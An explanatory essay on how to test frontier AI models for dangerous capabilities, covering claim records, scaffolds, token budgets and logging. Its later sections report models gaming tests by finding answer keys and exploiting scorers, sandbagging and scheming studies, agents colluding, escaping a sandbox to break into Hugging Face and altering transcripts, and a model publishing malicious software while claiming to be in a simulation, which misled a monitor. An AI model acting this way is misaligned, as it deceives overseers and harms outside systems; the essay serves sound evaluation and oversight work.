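A test of safeguards has to use attacks that match the adversary named in the claim. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single method that got past the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. They built a custom scaffold to reuse the method across requests. If they had tried only simple prompts, a good result would have shown only that the safeguards resisted simple prompts.

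Developers can easily mistake a comparison between models for a measure of what a model can do. Suppose a new model scores no higher than the last one in the same scaffold, and the developer concludes that it is no more dangerous. That conclusion could be wrong even if the comparison is accurate, because the old scaffold may lack a tool that only the new model can use well.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in how outsiders test its models, and it warns that too large a budget can make a problem look worse than it is. The distinction is still useful, and it gives grounds to criticize OpenAI's own reports when they draw broad conclusions from narrow tests. OpenAI does not settle how to test claims about a model's propensities.

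### What to publish

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, test construction, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of results. Reviewers give the developer's report on the model one point, half a point or no points for each criterion. They count only what is in that report, so that readers do not have to piece the evidence together from several documents. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion.

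Several criteria concern the claim itself. A developer should state:

- who the attacker is, what route to harm the test addresses, and which ability matters
- which scores would rule the capability in or out, and whether the developer chose them before the test
- what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer lodged this with a credible outsider beforehand
- how better tools and elicitation might improve the model's performance over the next three to six months
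- how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

In one sample answer, a fictional company gives the British and American government institutes a list of five conditions before testing. The conditions include scoring above the human expert average on at least two benchmarks and improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. If the model meets three of the five, the company must move it to a higher risk level. A company that had submitted such a list could not quietly change its interpretation later.

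Publishing some details would help an attacker, so the developer can give them to an independent body, which then confirms them publicly. STREAM's main weakness as a safeguard is its limited scope. It assesses only how clearly a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can still earn full marks. The first version also covers only benchmarks, although McCaslin and colleagues expect others could extend it to hacking fairly easily.

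### An example: breaking into a small company's network

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI agent would help a moderately skilled person break into a small company's network. CSIS recommends specifying the harmful outcome, the resources the attacker already has, the bottleneck the model removes and the obstacles that remain. The context-mechanism-outcome format from realist evaluation has room for all of these:

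- **Context:** someone who manages computers for a living, but has never broken into a network, has ordinary access to the agent. The target company uses common business software and employs nobody to watch for intruders.
- **Mechanism:** the agent explains what went wrong after each failure and suggests what to do next. The person trusts it enough to continue where they would otherwise have given up.
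- **Outcome:** more people of this kind gain control of the network within five days than would do so with the internet and existing tools.

The evaluator recruits 200 volunteers with the right background and randomly assigns them to two equal groups. Everyone tries to take over the same practice network, but only one group can use the agent, which has its safeguards switched off. The developer has said it will accept an uplift of less than 15 percentage points. That threshold is a judgement about acceptable risk and can't be determined by testing.

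Ten of 100 people succeed without the agent, and 14 of 100 succeed with it. The estimated uplift is 4 points and the upper 95 per cent confidence bound is about 12, which supports the claim that uplift is below 15 points. With 20 people in each group and similar success rates, the upper bound would have been about 22 points, and the claim would have remained unresolved.

The conclusion depends on six assumptions. In the table, "fails" means the old evidence no longer supports the assumption after the change, and "check" means the evidence might no longer support it.

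| Assumption | The model changes | The scaffold changes | The users change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Getting stuck is what stops most people | Check | Check | Fails |
| 2. The practice network resembles the likely targets | Holds | Holds | Check |
| 3. The volunteers resemble the likely attackers | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 4. The test brought out as much ability as these attackers could | Fails | Fails | Fails |
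| 5. The comparison group had the tools attackers have now | Holds | Holds | Check |
| 6. The scoring counted only genuine break-ins | Check | Check | Holds |

The fourth assumption fails in every case. Prompts and tools that suited the old model may not suit the new one, a better scaffold may bring out more of the model's ability, and more experienced users may get more from the same agent. A new model or scaffold can also undermine the first assumption. If the agent can do the whole job unattended, the person's persistence no longer matters, and the evaluator needs a new statement that describes a different mechanism.

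Reynolds recommends re-examining only the inferences that a change affects. If the model changes, for example, the evaluator could keep the practice network and perhaps the results from the group without the agent, but would have to test the agent again.

### The claim record

This first step produces a one-page record. Reynolds proposes a minimum of thirteen fields for such a record. The version below condenses them and adds the mechanism and a responsible person. Before the test, the evaluator completes every row except the last and gives a dated copy to someone outside the testing team.

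| Field | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent raises the share of moderately skilled people who can take over a small company's network within five days by less than 15 percentage points |
| Kind of claim | Elicited capability |
| Mechanism | The agent gets people past the points at which they would give up |
| System tested | The exact version of the model and scaffold, with safeguards off and the budget per person stated |
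| Evidence | 200 volunteers in two random groups, one practice network |
| Assumptions | The six in the table above, each with its evidence or the word "unsupported" |
| Known weaknesses | Volunteers may be less determined than criminals, and real attackers may take longer than five days |
| Not covered | Expert attackers, larger companies, an agent working alone, the strength of the safeguards |
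| Decision rule | Supported if the upper 95 per cent bound is below 15 points; defeated if the lower bound is above 15; otherwise unresolved, with the same protections as for "defeated" until further tests |
| Responsible person | A named member of staff |
| Expires | After six months, or sooner if: (a) the developer trains the model further or gives it a new type of input; (b) any scaffold clearly outperforms the tested one on the practice network; (c) the developer opens access to new groups or lets people download the model; (d) people start combining the agent with another model, or better tools become common; (e) a real incident contradicts the claim |
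| Result | 14 of 100 with the agent, 10 of 100 without; upper bound about 12 points; supported |

When the record expires, the claim returns to "unresolved", and the protections for that verdict apply even though nobody has shown the model to be dangerous. Each expiry condition should describe an observable event, and it becomes a retest trigger once a named person is responsible for watching for it and acting on it.

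## Choosing the scaffold, tools and effort used in the test

The claim record lists the scaffold and the budget as well as the model, because changing either can change a score as much as changing the model. Evaluators often have to use two set-ups, a fixed one to compare models and the strongest one available to support claims about elicited capability.

### How the set-up moves a score

The clearest evidence on scaffolds comes from everyday tasks rather than dangerous ones. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In another, it writes a full plan, then carries it out. In the most elaborate, it takes turns as planner, actor and rater. Each model attempted each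 question three times in each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent with ReAct and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater. This gap falls from 28 points to 14 if runs affected by a software fault at the provider are counted as failures instead of being excluded. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart on the same questions. Opus had the largest gap of the three Anthropic models on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

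Tools may explain part of the gap. The ReAct version had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, Opus gained about the same amount from each of these two scaffolds, which would make sense if the tools mattered more than the structure. Starace also left reasoning mode off for every model, so even the top scores may understate what the models can do.

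The token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with the same scaffold and much larger budgets than usual. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, although the test used only 12 of them. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added just 0.3 points.

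Token budgets also greatly affect results in hacking tests. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the length of task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. For the most capable models, that length rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget is most likely to run out on the longest ones.

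Allowing repeated answers raised scores by 6 to 17 points on the five benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues tested it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not. Evaluators should give the model the feedback a real attacker would have. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, but someone trying to grow a virus may wait much longer.

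The format of the answers can also affect the result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 60,112 scored answers from six models, which answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds. The four benchmarks measured properties such as bias and flattery rather than dangerous abilities. Two of the scaffolds lowered the overall safety score by less than 1 point. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of this drop may come from the test itself, because splitting a multiple-choice question usually removed the answer options.

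Gringras then gave models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. On the flattery questions, the models resisted the user's opinion in 34 per cent of multiple-choice answers and 53 per cent of open answers. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 85 to 76 per cent. The two formats used different scoring methods, so these gaps do not show that the models behaved differently.

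Averages can hide large differences between models. On the flattery benchmark, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An evaluator cannot assume that a scaffold that helped one model will help another. The evaluator should also check that each part of the scaffold receives the whole question.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on chosen examples, which can improve its skill at a task or remove its refusals. Evaluators should include it when attackers could do it, as they can with any model they can download. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), removing safeguards from two families of downloadable models added more dangerous capability in the larger models than in the smaller ones. Dangerous capability here is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying how often a model answers dangerous questions by its score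 on harmless ones.

### Weak set-ups in published research

Many published studies test models well behind the best ones available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. Where they could, they compared the best model in each paper with the best one on the market at the time of the test, using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

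The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not say when the tests took place. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and had a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

Papers also leave out much of the test set-up. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 18.4 per cent of the papers whose full text they could analyse gave the test date. Among those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2 per cent reported whether it was on. Among those that tested a model that could use tools, only 5.6 per cent reported whether it had access to any during the test.

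Nobody reran the tests, so the audit does not show that a newer model or a better set-up would have changed any paper's result. But it does give evaluators a reason to check which model the researchers used, and how, before citing an academic finding that "AI cannot do this". Companies have had the same problem with their own tests. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in 2024 that its testers had left out some basic elicitation techniques.

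### Two conditions for every important test

An evaluator can run each important test in two conditions. The **reference condition** keeps the set-up the same for every model so that their results can be compared. The **best-effort condition** uses the strongest scaffold and elicitation available at the time to find out what the newest model can do, and its result informs the safety decision.

| | Reference condition | Best-effort condition |
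|---|---|---|
| Set-up | The same tasks, scaffold, tools, prompts and budget for every model | The strongest set-up that the attackers named in the claim could realistically have |
| What it can show | Whether one model does better than another in this set-up | That a capable user can get at least this much from the model |
| What it cannot show | How dangerous the newest model is | The model's upper limit, or whether a rise since the last test came from the model |
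| Main cost | Keeping old software and old models available | Skilled staff and large token budgets |

Both conditions need the same scoring rules. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends always scoring answers in a comparable way. It advises evaluators to keep the prompts and settings the same when they want to compare answers directly, but to adapt the prompts and settings to the model when they want to know what it can do.

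The UK's AISI already does something similar. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of hacking tasks run with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute says this understates what models can do but lets it compare them over time. On larger simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens. The tasks differ as well as the budgets, so comparing the two sets of results cannot isolate the effect of the set-up.

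A reference condition can also misrepresent progress. In AISI's data for models released over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Evaluators should therefore run the reference condition at two or more fixed budgets if resources allow. They also need to watch for saturation. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the lower token limit.

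The best-effort condition is much more expensive than the reference condition. Suppose a test has 100 tasks with five attempts at each, and tokens cost $2 per million. The reference condition, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, costs at most $2,500, while the best-effort condition, with a limit of 50 million, costs up to $50,000 plus staff time. Starace notes that METR, a research non-profit, spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two models. Evaluators can save money by starting with a small token budget and continuing only the attempts that have not yet succeeded.

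### Separating the model's gain from the scaffold's

Suppose an evaluator tested the old model in last year's scaffold and has now tested the new model in this year's. The success rate has risen from 20 to 70 per cent. To find out why, the evaluator does a *crossed run*, which tests both models in both scaffolds on the same tasks. These results are invented:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
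| **Old model** | 20% | 35% |
| **New model** | 40% | 70% |

The 50-point rise has three parts:

- **Model:** 40 − 20 = 20 points, the gain from changing only the model.
- **Scaffold:** 35 − 20 = 15 points, the gain from changing only the scaffold.
- **Combination:** 50 − 20 − 15 = 15 points, the extra gain from changing both.

The combination of new model and new scaffold matters when the new model can use the scaffold better than the old model could. For example, the new scaffold might let a model keep notes during a long attack, and only the new model might use them well.

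This split starts from the old model in the old scaffold. In the new scaffold, the new model adds 35 points rather than 20. Both figures are correct, so the evaluator should publish all four success rates as well as the split.

If a company had only the old model's 20 per cent with the old scaffold and the new model's 70 per cent with the new one, it might credit the whole rise to the new model. If it tested the new model with only the old scaffold, it would report 40 per cent and, if the threshold were 60, wrongly conclude that the model was below it. The old model scores 35 per cent with the new scaffold, so if it is still on the market, it is now more dangerous than its original record suggests.

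The amount the combination adds is hard to estimate precisely, because the estimate depends on the results from all four cells. With 100 independent runs in each cell, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly −3 to 33 points, so the evaluator could not rule out that the combination added nothing. With 400 runs in each cell, it would be about 6 to 24 points. Using the same tasks in every cell usually makes the estimate more precise, because differences in task difficulty then affect all four results.

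A crossed run requires the old model, so evaluators should do it before the developer withdraws that model. If the tasks have also changed, evaluators first have to put the old and new tasks on one scale.

### Leaving a margin for better elicitation

A best-effort result shows what testers could elicit when they ran the test, but the safety decision has to hold until the claim record expires. The evaluator therefore adds a margin for techniques that people may discover before then. This margin quantifies the forecast of better elicitation that STREAM asks developers to publish.

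An evaluator can set the margin for future improvements in elicitation by checking how much past improvements raised the scores of unchanged models. Suppose a hacking test has a threshold of 60 per cent, the new model scores 48 in the best-effort condition, and the record expires in six months. In the last two six-month periods, better scaffolds and prompts raised unchanged models' scores by 8 and 14 points. The evaluator uses the larger gain, because underestimating a dangerous model is worse than protecting a harmless one too heavily. Adding 14 points to 48 gives an adjusted score of 62, so the developer applies the safeguards for models that reach the threshold.

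Two past gains are weak evidence, and gains in older models may underestimate the gain in a newer one. In the crossed run, the new scaffold added 15 points to the old model's score but 30 to the new model's. Evaluators should base the margin on the most recent model for which they have data and set it before they see the new result.

Published evidence suggests that margins may need to be large. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 per cent on a programming benchmark with weak elicitation and 62.2 per cent with strong elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* equates the gains from elicitation with those from using 5 to 20 times as much computing power in training. These figures compare weak with strong elicitation, so a tester who already uses the best current methods may need a smaller margin, but adding a few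 points cannot make up for a lack of effort in elicitation.

The margin also depends on the attacker. An amateur is unlikely to invent a better scaffold but may be able to download one someone else has published. A margin for amateurs therefore has to allow for tools that experts may release before the record expires.

METR's (2024) example protocol already included guidance on estimating a model's capability when testers have not fully elicited it. But a margin based on past gains does not cover deliberate underperformance by the model, which needs separate checks.

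### When to stop trying

A critic might object that a best-effort test is never finished, since there is always another prompt to try. A company could delay a decision indefinitely by continuing to test, or stop testing as soon as it got a reassuring result.

The test only has to bring out what the attackers in the claim could, however, so the evaluator can write down in advance when the work will end:

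- Stop if the score reaches the threshold, because further elicitation cannot undo the successes.
- Stop if the budget exceeds what the attackers in the claim could afford.
- Stop if a larger budget no longer helps much and the last three planned improvements have each added less than 2 points.
- If time or money runs out first, report the score as a lower bound and the claim as unresolved.

The second and third rules require a *budget curve*, which shows the share of tasks solved at each level of spending. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast the curve is still rising from the last doubling of the budget:

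slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 is described as weak growth. If a model scores 44 per cent at 25 million tokens and 47 per cent at 50 million, the slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10, so scores have not levelled off.

McFadyen and colleagues use this limit to describe their results, and using it as a stopping rule requires care. In a test with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes add 0.4 percentage points to the score and produce a slope of 1.3, which is over the limit. An evaluator with few runs may need a looser limit or more attempts. On the institute's short hacking tasks, all ten models were still above the limit at 50 million tokens, so the evaluator may have to decide when to stop based on what attackers could afford.

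A faulty scaffold can also keep performance flat even when the model is given more tokens. It may limit the number of steps, stop the model too soon or lose information during a long task. Evaluators should try at least one scaffold that works differently before concluding that more tokens do not help.

Testers who try many prompts may instead overestimate what the model can do on other tasks, because they may find a prompt that happens to suit the test tasks. To avoid this, they can develop the scaffold on practice tasks, stop changing it, and then run it once on tasks they have not used before.

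### What to log

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same mathematics test to the same model and got different results. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* recounts that they traced the difference to how they extracted the answers and how many tokens they allowed. A later evaluator needs details of this kind to repeat a run:

- **Model:** the exact version, the provider, the date and the model that actually answered. Gringras had to discard 2,000 records because an older version of Gemini had answered the questions.
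- **Settings:** reasoning mode and effort, sampling settings, which safeguards were on, and any fine-tuning with its data.
- **Scaffold:** the code, every prompt, and the method for shortening the record of a long task.
- **Tools:** versions, permissions and internet access, with the code for any simulated tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, wrote their simulated tools by hand because a language model imitating a tool could give different outputs each time.
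- **Limits:** tokens, time, steps and attempts, any feedback on wrong answers, and the rule for choosing which answer counts.
- **Tasks:** the version and identifier of each task, and whether testers used it for practice.
- **Scoring:** the code, any model that acted as judge, and the raw answers. Gringras found a false 48-point gap, caused by a fault in the code that extracted answers, only by reading the answers themselves.
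- **Failed runs:** the error and the rule for repeating them. Starace repeated runs that had not finished but never those with wrong answers, which would have raised the scores unfairly.
- **Elicitation history:** each change, the reason for it and its effect, including changes that did not help, with the staff time and money spent.

The log should also include the model's written reasoning where the provider makes it available. Starace did not save it, so could not tell what had triggered a content filter in 28 runs.

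Even a complete log is of little use if the tested model no longer exists, so developers should keep a copy of each model they test, and outside evaluators should agree on future access before they start. Either group can check the log by asking a colleague who did not work on the test to repeat ten tasks from it without help.

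## Checking whether the model's behaviour spoiled the result

A strong scaffold and a complete log do not make a score valid if the model achieved it through something other than the ability being tested. Four kinds of behaviour can make the score an unreliable measure of that ability.

| What the model does | Effect on a capability score | Conclusion at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test | Up or down, depending on what it does next | Any, but especially conclusions about how the model behaves |
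| Underperforms on purpose, or *sandbags* | Too low | "The model cannot do this" |
| Exploits the scoring | Too high | "The model can do this" |
| Finds the answers | Too high | "The model can do this" |

In 2025, the American government's testing institute, CAISI, searched its old test logs and found cases where models had looked up answers or exploited flaws in the scoring. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 looked up a published solution and submitted the answer three times. In another test, GPT-4o had to crash a server by exploiting a particular software flaw. It flooded the server with data instead, and the scoring program counted this as a success because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding. Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's tests, but attempts were much more common.

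A score that is too high may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, while one that is too low may lead it to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. Refusals and faulty tasks lower scores. AISI found refusals and faults in tool use when it reviewed 6,390 of its test transcripts.

### How well models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by asking the model, reading what it writes, or examining its internal activity.

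*EvalDetectBench* (2026) used 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or ordinary use, with material from 13 benchmarks. Their AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, was above 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An earlier benchmark found values of up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. These results show that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they think about it unprompted.

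Models' internal activity also suggests that they can tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the internal signal grew steadily with size across 15 models, so the problem will probably get worse as models grow.

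*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that Anthropic has published about its Claude models. Anthropic looked for internal signs that a model recognised it was being evaluated. It found them in about 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, and under 1 per cent of real conversations. In about 9 per cent of transcripts from a different test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it might be in an evaluation. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the paper concludes that a model's written remarks reveal only part of what it recognises.

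### Recognition changes conduct

The best evidence that recognising a test matters concerns what models tend to do, rather than what they can do. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, trained a model not to scheme (pursue aims covertly). The model then took covert actions less often, but it also became more aware of its situation. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model noticing the test.

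This was an experiment, so it shows cause and effect. But a test with that reasoning suppressed still differs in many ways from ordinary use, and the experiment does not measure how often the model would scheme there.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as the gap between the two settings:

ED = rate in test-like settings − rate in realistic settings

Suppose a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and the developer will accept at most 10 per cent in real use. If other evidence indicates that the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in real use, the real rate is 25 per cent, which is over the limit. More runs of the same kind would not reveal this. A model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average rate, over equal numbers of runs in each, as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

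An evaluator also cannot correct a result using only the rate at which the model recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 open models, in which how well a model detected a test could be a poor guide to how much it changed its behaviour in response.

### The effect on capability scores is less clear

Models have clearly raised at least some scores by recognising the test. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed from the style of the questions that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model then found and used the answer key.

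OpenAI reports that Apollo looked for the opposite effect in GPT-5.5. Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered 100 per cent of the questions correctly in two versions of the test and 99.6 per cent in a third. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected it was in an alignment test in 52 per cent of these samples, compared with none of the comparison samples.

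This is reassuring, since the model had a motive to underperform and did not. But a model that suspects its honesty is being tested may answer honestly for that reason, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a test without that suspicion. Anthropic's 26 per cent figure does not help, because the company did not measure whether recognition changed the model's performance on those problems.

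### How much cheating can move a result

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that all five models given hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat more often. The rates count only attempts that an automated monitor detected, so the true rates may be higher, but most attempts may not have affected a score. AISI's staff also read the transcripts behind its published results and know of no successful cheating that remains in those results.

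METR (2026) had much more trouble estimating the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
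|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It reasonably judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based that judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress rather than on its own test.

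### The ExploitGym break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to exploit software flaws to retrieve hidden flags. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database to cheat.

According to METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were sharing messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags.

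The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of it did not check the method, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared messages, which suggests that impossible or nearly impossible tasks drove much of the behaviour.

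A score from these runs cannot measure the skill ExploitGym was built to test, because the scorer accepted a correct flag no matter how the agent got it. The agents also shared information, so an evaluator cannot treat their attempts as independent when calculating a confidence interval.

The evaluator should void the score but record the break-in separately as a demonstrated capability, noting that it took hundreds of cooperating agents and a very large amount of computing. Marking the runs only as failures would discard the most important evidence, which is that the agents found unknown flaws in real systems and used them to break into a real company. OpenAI concluded that the abilities it had seen in simulations do apply in real settings.

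### Other tests that reached real systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The models' prompts described their environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic said in July that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise.

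By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident in transcripts its first search had missed, and had changed its explanation. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic reran the model from points within that transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic regrets drawing such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what it wrote.

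Here the models treated the real world as a simulation and behaved worse, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will recognise a simulation and behave better than it otherwise would. The scores are also hard to interpret because Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target in some runs, so a failure may reflect the faulty environment rather than a lack of skill.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents acting outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match what a human attacker would have. Some prompts contained an error that made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task.

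### Checks before and during the test

These incidents suggest several checks that an evaluator can make before collecting any results:

- **Solve every task by the intended route**, in the same environment the model will use. If nobody knows whether a task has a solution, limit the effort allowed and let the model report that it is stuck.
- **Test the isolation from inside.** Try to reach the internet from the machine the model will use, rather than relying on a setting or a partner's assurance. Anthropic and its partner both believed the connection was closed.
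- **Justify each permitted connection.** CAISI now runs coding tests offline but lets models in hacking tests install software and visit approved sites. This still carries some risk, since OpenAI's agents got out through a service meant only for installing software.
- **Monitor the test as it runs**, and give someone the authority to stop it. OpenAI had not applied its monitors to the ExploitGym runs. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.
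- **Put the rules in the prompt.** CAISI had told models not to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, though it considered downloading the program's source code legitimate. It rewrote the rule to allow this, because a rule that is too strict can hide what a real attacker could do.

Clear rules can reveal to the model that it is being tested, as when a prompt warns that a certain shortcut will count as a failure. To check whether this changes the model's behaviour, evaluators can run a sample of tasks with the rules worded as an employer might word them, and compare the results with those from the original wording.

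### Reading the transcripts

Long tests produce too much text for people to read in full, and spot checks can miss rare cheating. CAISI has several AI models review each transcript, and people check the cases those models flag. The reviewing models use CAISI's written list of prohibited behaviours, which includes examples of what counts and what does not. They became more reliable when CAISI also gave them the intended solution. CAISI advises starting with reviewing models that flag too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but won't see cases that no model flagged.

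Asking the model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the prohibited action in 40 per cent of its cases. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87 per cent of its cases, because it decides when to reason in writing.

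A model's written reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have overlooked what Mythos 5 did because the monitor accepted the model's written claims that it was in a simulation. Reviewers should therefore judge the actions separately from the explanation. The record of actions may be unreliable as well. METR and Redwood Research found small alterations by agents in about 7 per cent of the ExploitGym transcripts they evaluated. Evaluators therefore need network and system logs that the model cannot reach, to compare with the transcript.

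### Rules for suspect runs

Evaluators should add rules like these to the claim record before the test, so that nobody can choose a treatment to suit the scores:

| Finding | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The model exploited the scoring or found the answer | Report the result with the run as a failure, discarded and as a success; close the loophole and repeat the task |
| The model refused | Repeat with a version that refuses less; otherwise treat the score as a lower bound |
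| The task was faulty or impossible | Remove it for every model in the comparison |
| The model left the test environment | Stop the test, void the score and report the conduct separately |
| The transcript is incomplete or altered | Treat the run as suspect, even if the answer is correct |
| The model may have underperformed on purpose | Keep the score, but do not use it to rule out the capability |

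CAISI suggests discarding runs in which the model cheated if cheating is rare, and marking them as failures if it is common. That suits a ranking of models, where the main concern is an undeserved high score. In a dangerous-capability test, marking these runs as failures can make a model look safer than it is.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of hacking tasks, and the threshold is a 45 per cent success rate. Reviewers find 40 honest successes, 10 successes by cheating and 50 failures. The score is 40 per cent if the cheating runs count as failures, 44 per cent if they are excluded, and 50 per cent if they count as successes. The model might have solved some or all of those ten tasks honestly if the shortcut had been closed, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 50 per cent. The threshold lies within that range, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the model is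 below it without repeating the ten tasks with the shortcut closed.

Reviewers also miss some cheating. If they catch 80 per cent of it in transcripts where the evaluator already knows whether the model cheated, the 10 cases they found imply about 12.5 in total. Two or three of the 40 successes counted as honest probably involved cheating too, so the evaluator should lower the bottom of the range to about 37 per cent.

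### Looking for hidden ability

Transcript review works best for catching cheating, because a false success usually leaves traces in the model's actions. Deliberate failure is harder to detect, because a model that fails on purpose may give the same wrong answer as one that lacks the skill.

Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance by changing the model's apparent incentives, as Apollo did, and checking whether its score changes. They can also fine-tune the model on a few correct answers. If the score then rises much more than so little training should produce, that suggests the model already had the ability.

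Evaluators can test their methods for detecting deliberate underperformance with the design in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepares a group of models, some of which underperform on purpose, and a second team tries to identify those models without being told which they are. AISI evaluated ten detection methods in a game of this kind. A method that fails in the game deserves little trust, but one that succeeds might still miss a model that learned to underperform in some other way.

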